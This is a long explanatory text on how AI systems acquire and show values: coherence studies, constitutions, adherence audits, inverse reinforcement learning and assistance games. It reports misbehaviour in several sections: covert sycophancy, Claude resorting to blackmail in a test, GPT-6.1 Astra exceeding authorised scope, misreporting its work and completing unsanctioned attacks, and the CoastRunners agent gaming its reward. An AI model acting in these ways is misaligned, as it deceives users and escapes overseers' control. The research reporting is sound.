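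Another way to test coherence is to keep the question the same and improve one of the options. Someone who prefers a week by the sea to a new bicycle should still prefer it when the hotel gets better. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applies this test using 100 "ladders". Each ladder starts from one of the outcomes in the 2025 study and adds three weaker and three stronger versions. A ladder about religious freedom might run from permission to pray at home to full legal protection for public worship. Models chose between each version and the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one.

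On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases, each case being one ladder tested against one statement. They could distinguish stronger versions from weaker ones, since they picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when the two competed directly. Size didn't explain which models passed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, passed in 60.0% of cases, while the far more capable GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6%, even with reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, taking the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but GLM-4.5's fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

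The pass rate is flawed, however, because a model that rejects every version of an outcome, weak or strong, produces a flat line, which counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its choices showed a significant trend across the versions in only 58.0% of cases, the lowest share of any model. The model with the lowest pass rate, a version of GLM-4.5 that had only the first stage of training, showed a trend in 87.4%. A model can therefore score well partly by ignoring the improvements, so the ranking of models probably means little. The reversals are harder to explain away, because a model that picks an outcome less often after it has been improved doesn't rank those outcomes consistently.

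### Preferences without motives

All these choices were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 models carry out the task it chose. In one experiment, a model could sort a list of words or a list twice as long. In another version, it could write some metaphors or twice as many. For the same amount of output, models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

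Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Such a question scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar one, which means a model would choose it over the other about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model doesn't flatter anyone but avoids having to disappoint them.

Developers probably didn't intend either preference, since many customers want an AI for dull work and honest answers. Wang and colleagues couldn't trace where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models from before the later stages of training. When the choice was between questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. For professional work tasks, the correlation shrank to −0.25 and was no longer significant once they left out models that strongly favoured the first or second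 position. The claim that coherence rises with capability therefore holds for some kinds of choice but is doubtful for others.

A model can have consistent preferences without being motivated by them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this in seven models. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the offers.

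Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| Comparison | How often the judges chose the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference, since the margin of error on the 51.2% includes 50%. The models could have done better, because a plea for effort improved their work. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, but an equally fictional sponsor made their work worse when the outcome was harmful. That decline could come from training against helping with harm, which would affect any model and wouldn't require it to have its own ranking of outcomes.

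Zhu therefore has a point about motives. The utilities describe what a model chooses when forced to choose, and in this experiment the model didn't work harder for the outcomes it ranked highest. But the broader claim that language models have no values is hard to reconcile with the finding that 20 models all avoid unwelcome truths. A household robot with the same tendency might fail to mention that it had broken a glass, even if it had no motive to deceive.

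### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's chatbot Claude expressed in real use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgment and not just facts. To protect privacy, they had a language model read the conversations and label the values Claude expressed. It found 3,307 different values, and in a check, human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

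The most common values were "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the conversations, and many of these depended on the task. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people wanted relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events. It often repeated a value that the user had stated, such as "authenticity". In 3.0% of the conversations it strongly resisted the user, typically over requests likely to break Anthropic's rules.

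These labels describe Claude's answers and shouldn't be treated as their causes. A helpful answer gets the label "helpfulness" whether or not the model has anything inside it that corresponds to the word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labelling and also took part in most of the conversations, so it may have judged its own answers generously or missed its own habits. Huang and colleagues found that many of the values match the aims of Claude's training, which are to be helpful, honest and harmless. That fits the idea that a developer's stated principles can influence behaviour, though it doesn't show how much they contributed.

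### From a text to a change in behaviour

Suppose a developer wants an office agent to follow the principle "Stay within the task the user has authorised, and ask before going beyond it". A user tells the agent to free up space on a shared drive by deleting old drafts. There are few drafts, but next to them is a huge folder of photographs. The developer wants the agent to ask before it touches the photographs.

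In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, one way to train a model on written principles. The model first answers a prompt, then criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it. Developers train the model to produce the revised answers directly. In a second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, and a model given the principles picks the better of each pair. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, much as they use people's choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pourdavood's *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* describes the method as a transparent alternative to relying on human feedback alone, but points out that particular groups of people write the constitutions, so the models may reflect those people's culture.

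OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from late 2024, applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers give such a model a prompt along with the relevant rules, and it reasons about how the rules apply. A second model, also given the rules, filters out poor attempts. The developers then train the first model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompts alone. Finally, reinforcement learning on new prompts makes the answers that best follow the rules more likely.

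Both methods end by changing numbers in a neural network. In a toy network with a single adjustable number z, the chance that the agent asks about the photographs might be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With z at −0.85, p is 0.30. When developers train on an example in which the agent asks, the standard update adds a multiple of 1 − p to z. If that multiple is 1, z rises to −0.15 and p to 0.46. A second such example raises p to 0.60. The agent is now more likely to ask, but z contains no words about photographs or permission. Training a real model changes billions of such numbers at once, and each also affects how the model answers many other prompts.

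Because of this sharing, lessons can spread to situations that no training example covered, though they don't always. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes training Claude on prompts very similar to a test in which it sometimes resorted to blackmail. The blackmail became much rarer, but Claude did no better on a separate set of alignment tests. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably improved its behaviour more widely. Descriptions of good character may therefore teach a model more than practice on prompts that resemble the test.

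Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) fits this approach. It contrasts clear rules with cultivating good judgment. In announcing it, Anthropic said that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it sensibly in new situations. The constitution keeps strict rules, called hard constraints, for a few high-stakes matters, where it prioritises predictability over flexibility. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It covers conflicting instructions, risky requests and default standards of honesty, among other things. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe it as a "north star" that OpenAI's systems are still moving towards, so it isn't meant to describe how the models behave now.

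A chatbot's constitution works differently from the explicit values in a value-driven design. In the (C, U, V) framework, the agent consults V in every cycle, so an engineer can change its next decision by editing V. A chatbot doesn't look up its constitution before each answer, so if Anthropic deleted a sentence from Claude's, the deletion would affect Claude's behavior only after more training. Developers can also put the principles into the prompt, where an edit takes effect at once, but the network's learned weights still determine how much the principles influence the model's answers.

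People can therefore read what the developers wanted but not what the model learned. Mazeika and colleagues recovered part of what models had learned by training a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probe worked almost as well as the utilities fitted to the model's choices. But they had to collect those choices before they could train the probe. The probe also gives only a score for each outcome, not the reason for it, so it couldn't show whether an agent had learned "ask before exceeding the task" or merely "leave photographs alone".

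### How well models keep to their principles

Developers and outside researchers can't read a model's values directly, so they have to test its behaviour against the written principles. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports one of the broadest audits. The researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated auditor then held conversations with the models designed to provoke violations, and the researchers checked the suspicious conversations against the text. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 among Anthropic's models, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 among OpenAI's.

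The improvement may come partly from the constitution, since Sonnet 4 had no special training on it, but the later models also differ from Sonnet 4 in many other ways. An ablation that trained the same model with and without the constitution would separate the constitution's effect from that of the other differences.

There is some reason to doubt that written principles are the main cause of models' compliance with them. *BMMS* (2026) tested models under pressure on the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, while two models from other developers violated 22.0% and 23.2%. Those developers presumably didn't train their models to follow OpenAI's rules, although the Model Spec is public and may have been in their training data. General training in good behaviour may therefore reduce violations more than training on a particular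 document. Every model, including those from neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, also did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, so a developer could lower its violation rate just by writing easier rules.

The tests that produced rates of 3.6% and 31.7% for two recent OpenAI models used different rules, pressure and ways of counting, so the rates can differ without contradicting each other. Neither measures how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

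Judging is another source of error. *SpecEval* (2025) used each developer's own model to judge whether its answers met the developer's guidelines, and found a gap of nearly 20% between the most and least consistent developers. The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of three models from different companies, which makes it less likely that the models were simply favouring their own developer's answers. But the rules can also be unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the judge could call a response "compliant", "non-compliant" or, if the Model Spec doesn't settle whether it is acceptable, "ambiguous".

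Any polite, cautious chatbot would follow many of the rules in these documents anyway. Anthropic tried to account for this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. *Constitutional Adherence* explains that an investigator model looked for situations in which the constitution asks for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. It then scored Claude from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. This is a better test of whether the document itself has had an effect, because competent but unremarkable behaviour scores 0.

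### GPT-6.1 Astra

The principle in the shared-drive example resembles one in the Model Spec, which says that agents should act within an agreed scope of autonomy and pause for approval when appropriate. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* pointed out that OpenAI's system card for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, discussed sandboxes and data destruction but didn't clearly test this broader behaviour.

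In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or telling users about its work.

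Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gets better at working around obstacles will also meet some that people put there on purpose, such as a password on the folder of photographs. This may be what went wrong, but OpenAI has yet to investigate the cause.

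Tests of the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that ignorance of the rules wasn't the whole problem. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it continued after the instructions said that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

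The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, a model that can state a limit and then justify breaking it is a problem for any method that relies on the model's reasoning to apply the rules. The written principle didn't prevent the fault, but it made the fault easier to find because testers knew what to look for.

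### Following the letter of a reward

In those runs, Astra broke a rule it could state. A system can also fail by following its written objective exactly, like the robot that tips over the kitchen table.

A real example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI's researchers used those points as the reward. The learning agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

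An example with made-up numbers shows why circling scored more points than racing. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to complete, so a good racer scores 600. If an agent in the lagoon hits three targets per circle and each circle takes five seconds, it scores 720 in the same two minutes. Designers could add a bonus for finishing, but it would have to exceed 120 points to make racing score higher. If the game ran for four minutes, the agent could score 1,440 by circling, and the bonus would have to exceed 840. A designer who tested only the two-minute game might think a bonus of 200 was enough.

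The reward function was short, explicit and easy to read, but the people who read it overlooked the lagoon until the agent found it. Being able to read the rule helped mainly afterwards, when the researchers had watched the boat circling and could see which part of the reward was responsible. GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, has no single line for OpenAI to correct.

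## How can a machine infer what a person values from what the person does?

OpenAI's researchers wrote down a reward for the boat race and got an agent that circled a lagoon. They could instead have recorded people playing and inferred the reward from what the players did. Players who head for the finish line when they could stay and collect points presumably care about finishing. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour.

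In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. Among the reward functions that fit, the algorithms choose one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. The chosen function isn't guaranteed to be the person's real one. Later researchers often keep several candidates and give each a probability.

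### A mug and a laptop

Suppose Ana carries a full mug of coffee across the living room. The shortest path has length 4 but passes over an open laptop. She takes a path of length 6 that avoids the laptop. A robot watching her has to work out whether she cares about the laptop or just happened to go that way.

Let her reward be minus the length of the path, minus a further w if the path crosses the laptop. The robot considers two possibilities, w = 0 (she doesn't care) and w = 5 (she does), and starts by treating them as equally likely. It also needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which

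P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the best path. Bayes's rule then turns the choice into evidence:

P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

| | w = 0 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the long path | −6 | −6 |
| Reward of the short path | −4 | −9 |
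| Chance of taking the long path, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Chance of taking the long path, β = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

With β at 1, the probability that w is 5 rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or 89%. With β at 0.1 it rises only to 56%, because someone that erratic might easily have taken the long path for no reason. The robot would then need to see nine such trips to become as confident as it would be after one trip with β at 1.

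The choice is much weaker evidence of how strongly she cares. If we add a third possibility, w = 50, and make all three equally likely at the start, then after one trip with β at 1 the probabilities are 6% for w = 0, 46% for w = 5 and 48% for w = 50. A detour of two steps is so short that anyone who cares at all will probably take it. If the only way round had a length of 20, Ana would probably carry the mug over the laptop if w were 5, but would still go round if w were 50. The robot therefore learns most about the strength of a concern when acting on it takes a lot of effort.

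Somebody also has to choose a value for β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann formula by imagining a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. The formula follows if the robot assumes nothing else about the person, and a wider margin means a lower β. This explains the formula's shape but doesn't determine how wide Ana's margin is, and critics argue that behaviour alone can't reveal both her preferences and her lapses.

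The robot must also know what her options were. If a chair blocked the short path, she had no choice to make, so the probability that she cares should stay at 50%. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot risks inferring the wrong values whenever it has to guess the options.

### Comparisons between two answers

When there are exactly two options, A and B, the same formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

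where r is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank things from pairwise comparisons. It is also the usual formula behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. There r is the reward model's score for an answer, and developers usually set β to 1.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. It then predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first answer. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks the first answer and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Training changes the scores a little in the first case and a lot in the second. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model settles on scores that predict what people choose.

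Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. Adding 100 to both scores leaves it at 73%, so comparisons can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good. If a chatbot offers two bad answers about a medicine, the less bad one still gets the higher score.

A comparison also carries less information than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If two paths both reach the goal and a person prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A person who demonstrates a path rejects every other path, including those that end in the wrong place. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

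### Stop buttons and unbroken vases

People reveal preferences in many ways that don't look like choices. Jeon and colleagues extend the same formula to these by having the researcher list the options the person had, even if nobody presented them as options, and specify what each would have made the robot do. When someone pushes a robot's arm, for instance, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each corresponds to an adjusted movement.

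Ana can also choose between pressing the robot's stop button and doing nothing. Suppose the robot is carrying the mug along the short path this time, and delivering it to the sofa is worth 6 points. If Ana lets the robot continue, the total is 6 − 4 − w. If she stops it after one step, the total is −1, since the mug never arrives. With β at 1, she presses the button with probability 0.05 if w is 0 and 0.88 if w is 5. One press therefore raises the probability that she cares about the laptop from 50% to 95%.

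The robot also treats inaction as evidence. If the mug passes over the laptop and Ana doesn't press the button, the probability falls to 11%. That is reasonable if she was watching and could reach the button, but if she was on the phone in the next room, the robot has mistaken her absence for permission. Outside this example, a press is ambiguous too. Ana may have stopped the robot to answer the door, but the robot attributes the press to the laptop because its designers gave it no other explanation.

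A robot needs similar reasoning to interpret instructions. It could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever, but a person who wanted that would have said something else. The robot can rule out standing still by considering what else the person could have said. The form of the feedback may also be informative. Someone who lunges for the stop button when she could have spoken probably thinks the matter is urgent.

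If each piece of evidence is independent given the person's reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Ana's own detour and her press of the stop button together make w = 5 more than 99% likely.

A robot can learn what a person values even without seeing them act, by looking at the state of a room they have used. Suppose Ana has carried coffee across the living room 20 times, and each trip over the laptop has a 10% chance of ruining it. If she doesn't care about the laptop, she takes the short path over it 88% of the time, and it has only a 16% chance of surviving all 20 trips. If she does care, it has a 91% chance. A robot that arrives afterward and finds the laptop working can infer an 85% probability that she cares about it.

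Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate reward function θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The algorithm then picks the θ that makes the present state most likely. Shah and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds where a simulated woman, Alice, had been active before the robot arrived. The robot's written reward left something out. For example, it rewarded reaching a purple door but didn't mention the vase in the way. They compared the algorithm with three alternatives: following the written reward alone, penalising any departure from the room's original state, and penalising actions that put some states out of reach.

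| Test | Written reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pick apples, as Alice had | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Avoid a vase Alice never went near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

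The robot penalized for change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred what people value left the train running, because it had moved around a lot and nobody had broken it. This robot also picked apples without an explicit reward for doing so, because Alice had already put two in a basket.

The algorithm failed with the last vase because Alice had no reason to walk there, so she would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking it and walked straight through. It knew where Alice had started. If it had been unsure, it would also have considered histories in which she might have broken the vase. In the battery test, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run but also that she disliked batteries, since she had used one up. The mistake was harmless there,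 but a robot with the same belief might get rid of her other batteries.

In these tests, people also gave the robot an exact model of its world and chose the features it considered, such as the number of broken vases. The living-room example relies on the same kind of input, because if Ana's mug had a lid, a dry laptop would reveal nothing. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of this input with learning. Their algorithm learned its own features and how to simulate actions backwards in time. It could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot of an agent using that skill, though working out what a family cares about is much harder.

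### Acting while unsure

A robot that has inferred a person's reward function should use it to help the person rather than simply adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning. The robot should fetch them coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Their alternative is a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ is whatever determines the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does. Russell proposes this approach as a remedy for the danger of a fixed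 objective.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose it has to carry the mug and still thinks w = 0 and w = 5 are equally likely. The short path has an expected reward of −4 − 2.5 = −6.5, so if it can't ask, it should take the long path and get −6. If it asks Ana first, it will learn which path is better and get −4 or −6, an average of −5. Even if bothering her reduces the reward by 0.5, asking is still better, with an average of −5.5. But once the robot has seen her walk round the laptop and is 89% sure that she cares, asking gives an average of about −6.3, including the 0.5 reduction. The long path still gives −6, so the robot should take it without asking.

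The person also has a reason to teach, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out by assuming that people just do what is best at the time. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth the most at first, 1.02, but the robot then infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. One of each is worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the start, the person gains about 4.1 overall.

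In a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that just maximised reward. For example, the teaching path visited both areas with high reward, while the expert's path went to the best one and stayed there. The robot learned best when it assumed that the demonstrator made a moderate amount of error. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many preferences that would lead to the same path. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew how the robot learned, whereas Ana may have no idea what a robot will conclude from the way she carries a mug.

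Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every preference the person might have and everything it might learn later. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the person knows θ to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. Even so, most published games stayed tiny, with about ten possible goals or fewer and tasks such as collecting lemons.

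### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a much larger problem. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

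PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

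AssistanceZero instead separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero with a neural network that makes four predictions: which action looks good, how much reward will follow, which block belongs in each place, and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to search possible futures before acting. In training, it played with a simulated builder and received the true plan after each game.

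The choice of simulated builder mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models with them. A reinforcement learner with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann-rational choice, predicted people's actions worst. It had finished 79% of the house after three minutes, when people had finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise, piKL, combined imitation with search. It had finished 26% after three minutes and 91% after twenty, when people had finished 95%.

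The formula in the mug example may describe a choice between two paths reasonably well, but over a task with hundreds of steps, people pause, wander and change their minds in ways that a simple reward plus some noise doesn't capture.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next piece of code. The other was trained the same way, then on recordings of an expert human assistant. The first three columns of results come from simulated builders, and the ratings come from real people.

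| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Trained on expert recordings | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra row. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. Breaking a block is evidence about the person's plan, and since houses tend to have walls of even height,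 it suggests that the whole row should go.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, in which raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers. They didn't compare the two directly because, they say, raters would have to judge single moves, and nobody can say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The experiment therefore shows only that the assistant beats imitation in this game. The imitation model trained on expert recordings also had very few of them, since the expert took part in only half of the 18 sessions.

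The bigger limit is that AssistanceZero could check its guesses thousands of times in training against a known plan, which for a house is a grid of blocks. Nobody has a similar record of what Ana values. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large collection of task descriptions, then having one model play a person with one of those tasks and another judge whether the assistant completed it. A coding assistant could work towards tests that the user can't see, which would reward it for fixing bugs the user hasn't noticed. Such training could teach a chatbot to ask better questions about what someone wants, but on contested matters the chatbot would learn the judging model's standard of success.

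### Inferring named values

A reward function may predict Ana's choices without capturing her reasons for them. Sotala shows why reasons matter with an example from American law, which once gave landowners control of all the space above their land. Aeroplanes made that rule unworkable, and Congress declared the air a public highway, a decision the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. A machine that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have predicted that they would give it up so readily, but it might have done so if it had also learned why they wanted ownership.

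Some researchers therefore try to infer named values, such as sustainability or comfort, and their order of priority. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a three-step process that Liscio and colleagues proposed. Researchers first identify the values that matter in a given setting, then estimate each person's priorities, and then combine the priorities of different people.

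*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second step using a real survey. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked 1,376 people about its energy policy. Each person divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. The explanations help because the same choice can come from different values. Someone who supports a subsidy for solar panels may care about the climate, the electricity bill or both.

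When a person's points and explanations suggested different priorities, Liscio and colleagues gave more weight to the explanations. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, people's values should appear in their explanations of their decisions. Taking these conflicts into account brought the estimates closer to the judgments of human evaluators. The researchers also tried asking for clarification first from the people whose points and explanations disagreed most, but this did no better than existing ways of choosing whom to ask.

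The evaluators were judging other people's values, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the estimates were right. Written reasons can also mislead. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition, so some of the explanations may be justifications they thought of afterwards. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are studying deliberation in public decisions, where the reasons people are willing to give matter in their own right. Their argument seems fair for an energy policy but less so for a household robot, since Ben may say he values tidiness but never tidy up.

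Language models greatly reduce the work of reading such texts, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues used software to infer the values of the people they simulated. But a score inferred from a restaurant review needs the same kind of check against the person's own account.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents* infers values from behaviour instead of explanations. Once its method has a reward function for each named value, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much weight each agent gives to that value. For example, a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability might choose between the city centre, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the less efficient route despite caring more about efficiency, and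 a program that looked only for the driver's top value would wrongly infer that it was sustainability.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents with known weights. In one test, firefighters balanced professionalism (good and safe practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002. The conditions were close to ideal, because the agents followed the model's assumptions and the algorithm could use their exact decision rules instead of a limited sample of behaviour.

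The other test used a road network based on Shanghai's, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced every agent's choice of routes but often got the weights wrong. For one simulated driver, whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so a driver who cared only about time and comfort looked the same as one who also cared about sustainability. The error makes no difference to choosing routes on those roads. But if the driver bought an electric car that used less energy on slow roads, a navigation system with the inferred weights might start suggesting slower routes to save energy, which the driver had never cared about.

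## What can a robot learn about values from touch and shared tasks?

People often correct a robot by hand. If a robot arm is about to carry a mug of coffee over Ana's laptop, she can push the arm aside without explaining why. Arms that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes them behave as if a spring connected them to their planned path. The robot gives way when Ana pushes, which keeps her safe, but it returns to the path as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the mug is past the laptop.

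Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that such a robot ignores useful information. Pushing takes effort, so if Ana pushed, the path was probably wrong, and so was the objective the robot used to choose it. Her push is therefore evidence about what she wants. The researchers worked out how a robot could use this evidence quickly enough to change the rest of the same movement.

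### From a push to new weights

The robot scores each path on a few features, such as its length and how close it comes to the laptop. The cost of a path is the sum of these features multiplied by their weights:

cost(path) = w · F(path)

Here F is the list of feature totals along the path and w is the list of weights. The robot follows the path with the lowest cost.

Ana's push moves the arm at one moment, but she presumably wants the mug to stay clear of the laptop for longer than that. The robot therefore treats its planned path like an elastic band with fixed ends and stretches it in the direction of the push:

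corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U is the push, μ sets how far the path bends, and A determines how the bend spreads to neighbouring points. The result is the robot's guess at the path Ana had in mind.

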